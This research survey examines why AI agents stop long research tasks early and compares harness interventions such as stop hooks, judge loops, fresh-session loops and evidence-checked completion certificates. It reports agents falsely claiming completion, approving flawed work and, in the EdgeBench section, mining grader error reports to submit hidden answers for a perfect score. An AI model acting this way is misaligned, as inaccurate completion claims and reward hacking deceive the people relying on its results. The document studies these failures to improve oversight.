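Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and harness on their 100 research tasks, and an AI judge checked the 800 runs for 45 failure patterns. It recorded 12,712 failures. About 3% of these, or roughly 386, were early stopping, fiddling with small local improvements, or sticking with a failed approach. The judge counted each pattern at most once per run, so early stopping affected at most 48% of the runs, and probably far fewer, because the 386 failures include the other two patterns.

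That figure is lower than the AutoLab figures, possibly because the judge looked only for agents that gave up at the first sign of difficulty. A run that ended early with a claim of success might not have counted.

Another pattern in their list may include many more premature submissions. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent wrote down a serious flaw in its work during the final review and then reported its conclusion unrevised. In one run, on forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems, the agent noticed that its baseline was broken, and a one-line fix would have repaired it. If such an agent had time left, it submitted prematurely by the usual definition, but Fei and colleagues count the run under this other pattern.

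### A benchmark where agents mostly run out of time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse of the AutoLab pattern in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. They gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, which include reproducing experiments, repairing scientific software and playing games. Each task consists of graded subtasks, and a run had to score at least 0.95 out of 1 to pass. Of 660 failed runs, 79% were still in progress when time ran out, and agents had ended only 19% (124 runs) themselves.

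These figures cover failed runs only, while Zheng and colleagues' figures cover every run, but this explains little of the gap. Only 50 runs passed, and even if the agent ended every one of those itself, self-stops would make up about a quarter of the total. (The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Seventeen models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, which should leave 732 failures and not 660.)

Most of the early exits scored far below a pass. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 when it stopped by itself, and Kimi K2.7 Code had the highest average, at 0.51. But Li and colleagues found 14 runs that stopped with a score of at least 0.75. On one task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

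### Why the rates differ

Early endings become more common as budgets lengthen from 90 minutes on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench to typically two hours on AutoLab and 20 hours on FrontierSWE. But half an hour seems far too little to explain the rise from about a quarter of runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench to about 60% on AutoLab. The same models also behaved quite differently on these two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 used a median of 21% of its budget on AutoLab, but worked for an average of 73 of the 90 minutes on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85. Comparing a median with a mean is inexact, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

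The harness does not seem to explain the difference in run length either. Xu et al. and Li et al. both used Terminus-2 for nearly all their runs, and with it Gemini 3.1 Pro took a median of 12 steps on AutoLab and an average of 148 on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Harnesses can matter in other comparisons, as MLE-bench suggests. Xu et al. also tried mini-swe-agent, which was designed for small code fixes, but models tended to submit so early that the researchers rewrote the harness's prompt.

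The tasks themselves are probably the main reason. An AutoLab task starts with a correct program, so an agent that makes it three times faster already has a respectable result to submit. Many tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench start with a deliberately broken project with several parts to repair. Li and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty by repeatedly running DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same 90-minute limit. Runs that hit the limit scored only 0.10 to 0.35 on average, depending on the model, so the agents could presumably see that much of the work was unfinished.

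But more unfinished work doesn't always keep an agent going. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave agents long tasks made by combining skills, at several sizes of workload. At the smallest size, 2.4% of failed final answers came from agents that had done less than a quarter of the work and had over 60% of their allowed attempts left. At the largest size, 47.5% did. These were not machine learning research tasks, and the figures leave out agents that never submitted a final answer. Still, agents may stop early both on tasks that look finished and on tasks that look too big. If so, the share of early stops need not rise or fall steadily with the amount of work.

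### Longer runs and newer models

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 much longer. In each of two runs, the agent received the central question of an unpublished machine learning paper, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. Measured by time, one agent stopped only slightly early. It announced that it was done 3.5 hours before the original deadline, having used 97% of the time, and after the extension it finished two hours before the new deadline.

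The agents did stop short by other measures. One run used just over a third of its credit and the other about 40%, although the instructions encouraged the agents to spend what remained. Both agents also settled on an approach too soon. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and ended it after five. The agents' own reviews never rated either paper good enough to accept, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues had only these two main runs and a check with another model, so their results are weak evidence of how often agents stop early. The runs do show that an agent can use nearly all of its time and still leave most of its credit unspent.

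*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on current models. It tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning. Time limits ranged from 4 to 18 hours, and each model attempted each task eight times. A score of 0 means the result was no better than the starting solution, and 100 means it matched an estimate of the best attainable result.

| Model | Average share of time limit used | Average score |
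|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92% | 32.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 11.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 63% | 7.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 12.4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 32% | 3.3 |
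| Inkling | 8% | 1.1 |

Agents submitted their final work before time ran out in 91% of these runs, a much higher rate than on AutoLab. But the strongest models mostly stopped late, and GPT-6 Astra typically submitted close to the time limit. Agents can therefore submit before the limit in most runs without leaving much time unused.

OpenAI's models look far more persistent here than GPT-5.5 did on AutoLab. Newer models may not be the only reason, since GPT-5.5 also kept working for most of the available time on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Two versions of Claude Fable ran on the same tasks, so comparing them is fairer. Version 5.1 used 65% of the available time and scored 29.1, while version 5.2 used 86% and scored 54.6. The newer version is presumably also more capable, so the extra time may explain only part of its gain.

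Across all 14 models, those that used more time generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 calculated from the table. This is the same kind of evidence as AutoLab's, with the same weakness. But Cole and colleagues also varied the time limit for six of the models, setting it as low as 1/128 of the full length. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used essentially all the time they were given, so a longer limit made them work longer, and each doubling of the limit raised their scores by roughly 5 points. For at least these two models, working longer probably does cause higher scores, though an agent may also plan differently when it knows it has more time.

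The Claude models, by contrast, finished early whether the time limit was a few minutes or many hours. Claude Fable 5.2 used between 82% and 88% of each limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 used between 60% and 75%.

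## Why do agents stop while time remains?

Nobody has fully explained why agents stop early. The best-documented pattern is that they stop soon after handing in a piece of work, usually claiming that the job is complete and seldom mentioning the time. A small share of runs end by accident. Experiments on web tasks show that either a long record of failed attempts or training on short episodes can make an agent quit early, but neither experiment used research agents.

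### Agents stop after handing in work

Agents may stop when they no longer make progress. This is hard to test across different models and tasks, because GPT-5.5 stops early on nearly every task and some tasks run out of easy improvements sooner than others. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time. They divided each time budget into steps of 2.5%, which is three minutes of a two-hour AutoLab task and half an hour on FrontierSWE. For example, if three runs of one model are all still working 40 minutes into a two-hour task and one stops within the next three minutes, the difference must come from how that run has gone so far, since the model, task and elapsed time are the same.

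Zheng and colleagues found that runs were less likely to stop the longer they had gone without improving, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of progress caused stops. Each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement multiplied its odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. For an AutoLab run that last improved 40 minutes ago, the odds of stopping would be about a third of those for a run that improved ten minutes ago.

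Agents were more likely to stop soon after a submission, and recent improvement had no separate effect. A new best score requires a new submission (on AutoLab, a saved version of the code that Zheng and colleagues graded afterwards), so a run that improved recently must also have submitted recently. When they added the time since the last submission to the regression, the effect of improvement disappeared. Each doubling of that time lowered the chance of stopping in the next step by about 1.1 percentage points on AutoLab and 1.8 on FrontierSWE. The current score made no detectable difference.

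Most agents stopped right after a submission that did not raise their best score. The last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs.

It is less clear whether submitting leads agents to stop. An agent that has already decided to stop may well save its files and tidy up first, so the decision would lead to the submission. The AutoLab records suggest this happens often. A keyword rule classified 21.3% of the saved versions as wrap-up work, and agents stopped within one step of 31.2% of those, compared with 4.6% of the rest. Tidying up rarely makes a program faster, which would also help explain why so few last submissions were new bests.

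Whether agents stop also depends on how their latest submission turned out. On AutoLab, they stopped within one step of 6.2% of new bests, 15.6% of submissions that repeated the previous score, and 13.8% of the others. After adjusting for the earlier score and the timing, Zheng and colleagues found that a new best made an immediate stop about 4 percentage points less likely. The corresponding difference on FrontierSWE was smaller and could be chance. A long period without improvement doesn't seem to make agents stop, but one disappointing submission might, so the paper's conclusion that agents stop after delivering work, and not when improvement ends, is a little too strong.

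Agents may also stop because they settle for a respectable result, but the evidence is weak. On FrontierSWE, a submission that passed the median final score of other models raised the chance of stopping in the next step by about 7 percentage points. The agents presumably didn't know that median, so passing it may only mark the stage at which a program starts to work properly. Passing the 75th percentile had no detectable effect, and on AutoLab the effect of passing the median could be due to chance.

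### Claims that the work is finished

The agents' final messages reveal more about what they thought they were doing. The table covers the 443 AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves. A run counts as overtaken if another run of the same model on the same task got a better result.

| Final message | Share of self-stops | Overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns | 26.4% | 24% |
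| Claims completion in some other way | about 60% | 46% |
| Announces a next step but makes no tool call | 5.0% | 68% |
| Contains a tool call written as plain text | 4.3% | 71% |
| Waits for approval from an absent user | 1.6% | not given |
| Other | 2.5% | not given |

The two kinds of completion claim make up 86.7% of self-stops, and in about 40% of those cases another run of the same model on the same task scored higher. The claims are often wrong, but they still carry some information. With three runs per model and task and no ties, two of every three runs would score below the best one. The accidental endings in the table are close to that rate, as expected if they came at arbitrary moments, while the completion claims are well below it, though ties at the maximum score may explain some of the difference. Claims of an optimum are the most reliable, but a higher score from another run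 of the same model showed about a quarter of them to be wrong.

An agent might wrongly think it has finished because it never discovered the rest of the work. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence of this, though it tests agents as advocates for patients, not on research tasks. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended when the agent called the finish tool with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation at all, so few of these agents had simply refused to start. *BABA-Bench* attributes the failures mainly to agents not finding the route through the case. An agent replicating a paper has a similar problem because it has to infer the grading criteria. PaperBench's models claimed that the instructions had asked for only a partial reproduction, so they may have misjudged the size of the job in this way.

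An agent may also stop early because it overrates its own work. In an engineering post on harnesses for building applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. This was worst in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results. A separate Claude agent acting as a reviewer was at first not much better. It found real problems, then rationalized approving the work anyway. The post gives no counts, so its claims rest on a developer's observations from reading many logs.

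Stopping too early is an easy mistake on research tasks. An AutoLab agent can time its program to the millisecond, but it has no way to measure how fast the program could become.

### Little attention to the clock

Only 3.4% of final messages on AutoLab mentioned time, and only 10.1% of runs ever checked the clock. If agents had been weighing the remaining hours against the chance of a better score, more of them would probably have checked. They therefore seem to leave time unused mostly through oversight.

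Ignoring the clock can't by itself explain why agents stop early. An agent that doesn't know the time could just as easily run over, and DeepSeek V4 Pro often did run out of time on AutoLab without submitting anything. But an agent that thinks it has finished is probably less likely to reconsider if it doesn't check the time. If it saw that 80 minutes were left, it might think of something else to try.

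Newer models may be better at keeping track of time. In Cole and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 used about the same share of its time under short and long limits, which would be hard to do without tracking it. A direct test would run the same agents with and without a visible countdown. Zheng and colleagues couldn't run this test because they worked from recorded runs.

### Accidental endings

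Accidents have the best-established cause, because the log records exactly what went wrong and we don't have to guess at the agent's motives. But they explain only a small share of early endings. They account for about 11% of the 443 self-stops, which is some 48 runs, or 6% of the 756 that Zheng and colleagues collected. The share could be higher with other models or harnesses. Fei and colleagues' two runs of Qwen3.7-Max show how serious a single accident can be, but they were chosen as examples and don't give a rate.

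### Does a long history make agents give up?

A run's conversation grows with every tool call. As it grows, an agent might wrap up because it expects to run out of context, or give up because the conversation has filled with failures.

The evidence for the first explanation comes mainly from Anthropic's engineers. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up prematurely as it approached what it believed was its context limit, a habit that developers call "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue did not fix this, so the engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. The habit was gone when they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". A company describing a fault in its own model is fairly credible,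 but neither post includes data on how often the fault occurred or how much work was lost because of it.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the same thing on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves required, up to 4,095 for twelve disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models read each failed attempt and judged whether the model had given up on the puzzle while claiming it lacked the room to solve it.

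| Model | Failures with a claim of too little room |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Some models clearly give up in this way. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks near the bottom, though it is the model whose tendency to wrap up early troubled Anthropic. The puzzle may be measuring something else, such as reluctance to write out thousands of moves. A single puzzle may also never bring a model close enough to its limit to trigger the behavior the engineers saw.

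Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the cause is a misjudgment of effort. Models that voiced the worry overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after finishing their answers, so the worry could have caused the overestimate. Reducing the complaints also did not always improve accuracy much. After the researchers trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful solutions that contained no such complaints, its rate of complaint on seven-disk puzzles fell from 63% to 34%, but its accuracy on them rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which appears to be one extra puzzle out of 30.

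There is better evidence for the second possibility, from agents that search the web to answer hard questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four open-weight models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before their context windows were full. This happened even on questions that the same model usually got right. The researchers also had a language model label each step of a search as making progress or struggling. Among searches of similar length, those with more struggling steps were generally more likely to end this way. Longer searches were also generally more likely to end this way than shorter ones with a similar share of struggling steps.

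The strongest evidence that an accumulated history can cause an agent to quit comes from an experiment in which Xia and colleagues changed the history. A correlation between long searches and failures would prove little on its own, since hard questions produce both. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer in 58.2% of its searches. When the harness replaced the history with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the rate fell to 1.4%. The agent made more than twice as many tool calls, and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. Asking it to continue while leaving the history alone changed almost nothing. However, 41.6% of the searches with summaries ended with no answer, most likely because they hit the limit of 100 turns.

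The content of an agent's conversation history may contribute to early stopping as much as its length does. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a long run on a GPU programming task in which several agents shared their findings through a system called CORAL. The agents made their last improvement after 231 million of a billion tokens. They then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions contained no tool call. CORAL prompted and restarted them, but each restarted agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and mostly decided to stop again. The solutions were probably not optimal, because Zhang and colleagues' own system, which starts every session afresh, beat CORAL on all three GPU tasks in their main comparison. But the two systems differ in several other ways, and none of the experiments isolates the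 effect of dropping the old conversation.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, suggests that context length alone may be less to blame. Success fell as tasks required more steps, but padding the context with extra text did not clearly make the decline steeper, and compressing the context made the decline worse. The study measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they stopped, so it doesn't contradict the search results, but it does give a reason not to assume that a shorter context is always better.

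For machine learning research, there is only one check on whether longer contexts make agents stop early, and it is indirect. Zheng and colleagues adjusted for context length and recent tool use on AutoLab and found that agents were still more likely to stop soon after an improvement. The link disappeared only when they added submission timing to the regression. Context length therefore doesn't explain why agents tend to stop after improvements. It could still make stopping more likely in general, but the check wasn't designed to test that.

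### Can training teach an agent to stop early?

Training can make an agent stop too early, at least in a small model. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, to use websites. Their examples mostly showed a single interaction, such as filtering a list with a slider, followed by a final step in which the agent declared itself done. After training, success on single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but the agent stopped far too soon on whole tasks, which chain several interactions together.

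| Benchmark | Median steps, before and after training | Success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWeb, unseen sites | 18, then 9 | 38.7%, then 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 40, then 8 | 27.1%, then 20.3% |
| WebVoyager | 80, then 9 | 45.5%, then 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100, then 14 | 17.9%, then 8.6% |

Because the same model took the same tests before and after, the training must have caused the change. To find out which part of the training was responsible, Pham-Dinh and colleagues repeated it without the final "done" steps. The early stops disappeared, and the agent used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of attempts on the two benchmarks where they tried this. But the success rate did not rise. It was 34.4% on MiniWeb and 22.5% on WebArena-Lite, neither reliably different from the rate with the "done" steps included.

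The agent had lost the habit of stopping but hadn't learned what to do next. When an untrained copy of the model split each task into single interactions and passed them on one at a time, success reached 58.1% and 36.4%. Some web tasks end with an answer, and an agent that never learned to finish gave worse answers, which was part of the problem. But removing the "done" steps also didn't help on tasks that needed no answer.

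This shows that early stopping can be a learned habit and that the length of the training episodes can determine it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have acquired the habit that way, since they are vastly larger and their developers train them by other methods as well as by imitation. Research agents may also benefit from longer runs even though the web agents did not. A web task passes or fails as a whole, whereas an AutoLab agent gets credit for one more speedup found in its last hour.

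A common suspicion is that training rewards frontier models for submitting tidy work. Training episodes that last for hours are expensive, so most are presumably short. If graders look only at the final result, a model gets no extra reward for continuing after it has a passing answer, and it might break that answer. Over many episodes, such training would favor models that reach a presentable result, stop and report success. Training for chat could add the habit of ending a reply with a summary or an offer of further help, which would also be consistent with the accidental endings.

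This explanation is still conjecture. It fits the submissions just before a stop and the confident final messages, but so does the simpler explanation that the agents had run out of ideas. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 suggests that a developer can remove one kind of early stopping, perhaps without trying to, but Anthropic doesn't identify in its posts what in the newer model was responsible. To test the explanation, a developer would have to train two copies of a strong model on the same research tasks, reward only one for improvements made after the first acceptable result, and compare how long each keeps working.

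## Do instructions to keep working suffice, or must the harness refuse the stop?

Instructions often don't suffice. PaperBench's BasicAgent prompt told models to work until the time limit, but most stopped early anyway. A harness that refuses to end the run can make it last as long as the researchers like, but it can't make the agent use the extra time well. How much the refusal adds to scores is also unclear, because two large 2026 studies used a stop hook in every run, leaving no runs without it for comparison.

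### From a request to a refusal

Developers have at least six ways to keep an agent working. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Intervention | How it works | What follows when the agent says it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The task prompt tells the agent to use all its time | The run ends |
| Continue message | The harness answers any reply without a tool call with a fixed message | The agent reads the message and gets another turn |
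| Stop hook | Extra code runs whenever the agent tries to finish, and blocks the ending | The same conversation goes on |
| Goal mode | The agent writes down a goal at the start, which stays active throughout the run | The run goes on until the agent marks the goal complete |
| Ralph loop | The harness starts one fresh session after another in the same folder, and each reads a progress file | That session ends and a new one begins |
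| Evidence check | A program compares the agent's claim with a record of its work | The run ends only if the record supports the claim |

The order is debatable. A goal mode lets the agent make the final decision on whether to stop, so in that respect it is weaker than a hook that blocks every attempt to stop.

A prompt instruction is weak mainly because the agent reads it at the start, and hours later it is a few lines at the top of a very long conversation. It may still influence the decision to stop, but it can't restart an agent that has stopped. The other five act when the agent tries to stop, or afterwards.

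Continue messages and stop hooks have nearly the same effect. Researchers who write their own loop, as Starace and colleagues did for IterativeAgent, can add a message whenever a reply contains no tool call. Those who use a finished product such as Claude Code or Codex attach a hook that the product runs when the agent tries to finish. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar technique, called budget forcing, within a single answer. They blocked a model's attempt to end its reasoning and added the word "Wait".

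Neither method forces the agent to do useful work. The agent can reply that it has already finished, receive the same message again, and repeat this until time runs out.

### A reworded prompt and an outside loop

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) at first hoped that better-worded instructions would be enough. Their agent, the open-source system Hermes running GPT-5.5, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. This isn't a machine learning task, but the agent follows a similar routine of changing a formula, running the model, comparing the score with a strong baseline and trying again.

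The original prompt already required the agent to reproduce the baseline, check its results globally and by region, and keep logs. The agent still tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Srinivasan and Paragiri then added a paragraph asking the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent began combining several mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and its best results were no better.

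The new paragraph suggested where to look for ideas, not how long to keep looking, so its failure doesn't show that a plain order to continue would have failed. BasicAgent's prompt did contain such an order, but the models that ignored it are now old. Some newer models may hardly need one, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 95% of the time they were given in Cole and colleagues' tests.

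Srinivasan and Paragiri next built a control loop outside the agent. A monitoring program launches the agent and controls its terminal. When the agent finishes an evaluation or goes idle, the program waits until the result files are complete and sends a summary to a judge, which is also GPT-5.5. Depending on the judge's verdict, the program sends nothing, corrects the agent, or reopens the run with new instructions. The agent's final report doesn't end the run, because only the program can do that. The agent most often stalled by going idle after concluding that it was done.

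Srinivasan and Paragiri describe two runs in which the loop prevented an early stop. In one, the loop rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped, but the agent still kept the baseline. In the other, the agent tried to stop with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline, and the loop required more work. The loop clearly led to more searching in both runs, but less clearly to better models. One of the strongest candidates in the study came from a run without the loop. They leave open how often the loop would change an outcome over many runs.

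Unlike a fixed message, a judge can notice what is wrong with the work. In one run the agent had two candidates with almost equal global scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The higher-scoring one made predictions for boreal forests much worse, lowering the regional score by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. The judge rejected it, and the run accepted the other. An agent told only to "keep improving the score" might well have kept the higher-scoring one. The judge and the agent were the same model, so they may miss some of the same problems, but a judge that didn't produce the candidate has no earlier reasoning to defend.

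### What agents found after declaring completion

The best evidence on stop hooks in AI research comes from *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). *Infrathon* tested six models once on each of 25 tasks, making 150 runs. In each task, the agent had to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models. The time budget was 12 hours for 11 tasks and 24 hours for the other 14. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, a stop hook prompted it to keep working.

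In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score rose during the second half of the budget, though this count includes improvements of any size. Among runs that already had a positive score halfway through, the median gain was 3.05%. Some of the smallest gains may be noise, since measured speeds vary a little and Hu and colleagues keep the best score from each run. But 33 runs gained more than 10%.

Some improvements came after long periods without progress. In 51 runs, the agent went at least a quarter of its budget (three or six hours) without a new best and then set one, and in 29 of those runs the new best was more than 1% higher. Qwen 3.8 Flash, working on a method for compressing a video model's memory, was stuck at 6.05 for nearly seven hours before reaching 8.58. If it had assumed it was finished and stopped during those hours, it would have missed an improvement of over 40%.

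The second halves of the 150 runs took up about 5,700 GPU-hours, half of the 11,376 that Hu and colleagues budgeted. Whether a median gain of 3% is worth that much compute depends on how widely people will use the resulting software. It could easily be worth it for code that runs on thousands of GPUs.

These figures measure the benefit of the extra time but don't isolate the hook's effect, because the 135 runs presumably include agents that never tried to stop and would have found the same improvements without it. Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence of the hook's effect from three runs in which an agent declared completion, received the prompt to continue and then improved its result.

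| Agent | Task | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Faster attention with low-precision numbers | 365.43 | 456.03 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Faster training of an image model from two teacher models | 40.81 | 46.53 | 14.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Faster data exchange and multiplication across GPUs | 219.28 | 235.19 | 7.3% |

Each case is good evidence of how much the hook helped that run, because without it the run would have ended at the lower score. GPT-6 Astra also appears in the table, which suggests that even models that usually work to the limit sometimes say they are finished too soon.

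The three cases can't give an average gain, however, because Hu and colleagues selected them to illustrate premature completion, and a run in which the agent went back to work and found no improvement would not have illustrated it. Suppose the hook had sent agents back to work in 60 runs. The published cases would be consistent with an average gain of about 0.8%, if no other run improved, or about 15%, if the three were typical.

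Researchers could settle this without new runs by reporting, for every run, both the score when the agent first tried to stop and the final score, and averaging the difference. The average might be slightly off, since an agent that has learned that nothing ends the run may declare completion more casually. But it would be far more informative than a few examples.

### EdgeBench's comparison of three ways to continue

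*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) has 134 tasks, each with at least 12 hours of work, in science, software, mathematics, optimization, office work and games. Its harness combines a stop hook with auto-resume, which restarts the agent after interruptions such as crashes and API failures. All five models in the main experiment kept improving with this support, and their average scores rose by 2.0 to 4.5 points out of 100 between the sixth and twelfth hours.

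In one run with such late progress, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detection from the raw detector data. Its best score was 52.3 after about four hours and 59.7 an hour later, when it had found a better calibration for the two orbiting objects. By the end it had reached 67.0. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, so it could easily have concluded at almost any point that the work was finished.

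ByteDance's researchers also tested whether a goal mode or a Ralph loop would outperform the standard harness, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 14 of the tasks. In goal mode, the harness prompts the agent to set a goal for the whole task and to mark it complete only after validating the work. In the Ralph loop, the agent works on the same files in each new session, and reads and updates a file called progress.md. The harness then adds the scorer's feedback to that file for the next session. A session could last up to two hours and a run could have up to 100 sessions, so filling the 12-hour budget took at least six sessions.

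| Model | Setting | Average score | Tasks better than standard | Tasks worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 42.6 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | Goal mode | 43.1 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ralph loop | 43.4 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 26.1 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | Goal mode | 31.8 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ralph loop | 27.6 | 9 | 5 |

This comparison covers different ways of continuing, and for GPT-5.5 the choice made less than a point of difference on average. It can't show what a stop hook adds, because the standard harness already has one.

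The only sizeable gain, GPT-5.4's 5.7 points with goal mode, is fragile. More than four fifths of it comes from two tasks. The score rose from 20.8 to 54.2 on a task about extending a web backend, and from 30.9 to 63.7 on one about building a program for symbolic integration. The average gain over the other 12 tasks was 1.2 points. GPT-5.4's API service was also unreliable, and some of its averages are based on one or two runs instead of three, including the one for symbolic integration with goal mode.

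The average changes are small, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot. With the Ralph loop, GPT-5.5's score rose from 38.5 to 62.2 on tracing the source of groundwater pollution and from 77.0 to 97.3 on writing advertising copy. It fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on building a compiler and from 75.1 to 58.6 on a formal proof. A fresh session may help when the agent is stuck on a bad idea and hurt when it needs to remember the details of a large piece of work. Each task had at most three runs, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

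The comparison missing from machine learning research exists in computer security. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) compared runs that ended when the agent stopped with runs that continued. The continued runs achieved more on average, with diminishing gains.

Longer runs also give agents more chances to cheat. While developing EdgeBench, ByteDance's researchers saw an agent use the error reports from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers to a problem about fluid flow. It then submitted a table of those answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best honest solution they saw scored 0.165. They revised or dropped the affected tasks and, among other changes, limited how often agents could submit. They don't say whether the stop hook contributed, but an agent that has to keep working after it runs out of honest ideas has more time to find ways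 to cheat.

### Agents that keep saying they are finished

A harness that refuses to let agents stop can achieve little. In the long CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agents spent more than three quarters of their tokens declaring their solutions optimal and waiting.

CORAL prompts an agent to reflect after every evaluation of a new solution, and to change direction after five consecutive evaluations without improvement. But an agent that only writes "this is optimal" submits nothing for evaluation, so the prompt to change direction presumably no longer reached agents once they stopped trying new solutions.

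Restarts didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each agent resuming the conversation in which it had decided to stop. Each further claim to be finished is added to that conversation and probably makes the case for stopping look stronger, so one more instruction to keep working is unlikely to change the agent's decision.

Xia and colleagues' web-search experiment supports this explanation, since replacing the history with a summary helped their agent far more than asking it to continue. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments don't test it, because every variant of their system, SLA, starts a fresh session for each piece of work.

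Their main results allow a rough check, because another system they tested, EvoX, also started a fresh agent for each new solution. If old conversations were the main problem, EvoX should usually have beaten CORAL. It beat CORAL on all three GPU programming tasks (0.710 against 0.552, 0.804 against 0.714 and 0.386 against 0.375) and on a cryptography problem. On a separate kernel task with three runs each, the two scored about the same. But EvoX lost on all four large software projects, scoring 65.4 against 90.7 on a Lua compiler and 10.7 against 23.3 on a Haskell project.

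Most of these are single runs, and EvoX and CORAL differ in many other ways. The pattern still makes some sense, because forgetting the last few hours of work sets back an agent halfway through writing a compiler much more than one tuning a small program. The benchmark experiments also support it: in both Infrathon and EdgeBench, one long run mostly beat several independent short ones.

Starting a fresh session is also not enough if that session receives too much information. Each SLA worker normally sees only its assignment, its current program and brief feedback. When Zhang and colleagues let the workers read the full record of the search and one another's programs, a full run on the kernel task ended with a program that took 1,336 clock cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for three normal runs, where fewer is better. This was only one run, but the gap is large compared with the spread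 among the normal runs. A Ralph loop could have a similar problem if every session writes in progress.md that the solution is optimal, because the next session reads that claim before it starts work.

### Accepting a stop only with evidence

The methods so far either accept the agent's claim that it is done or ignore it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a third option, in which a program checks the claim and ends the run only if the evidence supports it.

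Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists every item the answer must contain and what counts as evidence for it. During the run, the harness keeps a record of each tool call, including whether it succeeded and what it returned. To finish, the agent submits a certificate, which gives a value for each required item, names the records that support it and states how to calculate the value from them. A fixed program, with no language model involved, then checks that:

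- the certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool calls
- no required item is missing
- every cited record exists, comes from a successful call, and covers the right thing and the right dates
- the contract allows the stated calculation, and repeating it gives the agent's value

If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue. Suppose the task is to say which of two shops sold more in March, and the agent gives a plausible answer after looking up March for one shop and April for the other. The program would reject the answer because one of the cited records covers the wrong month.

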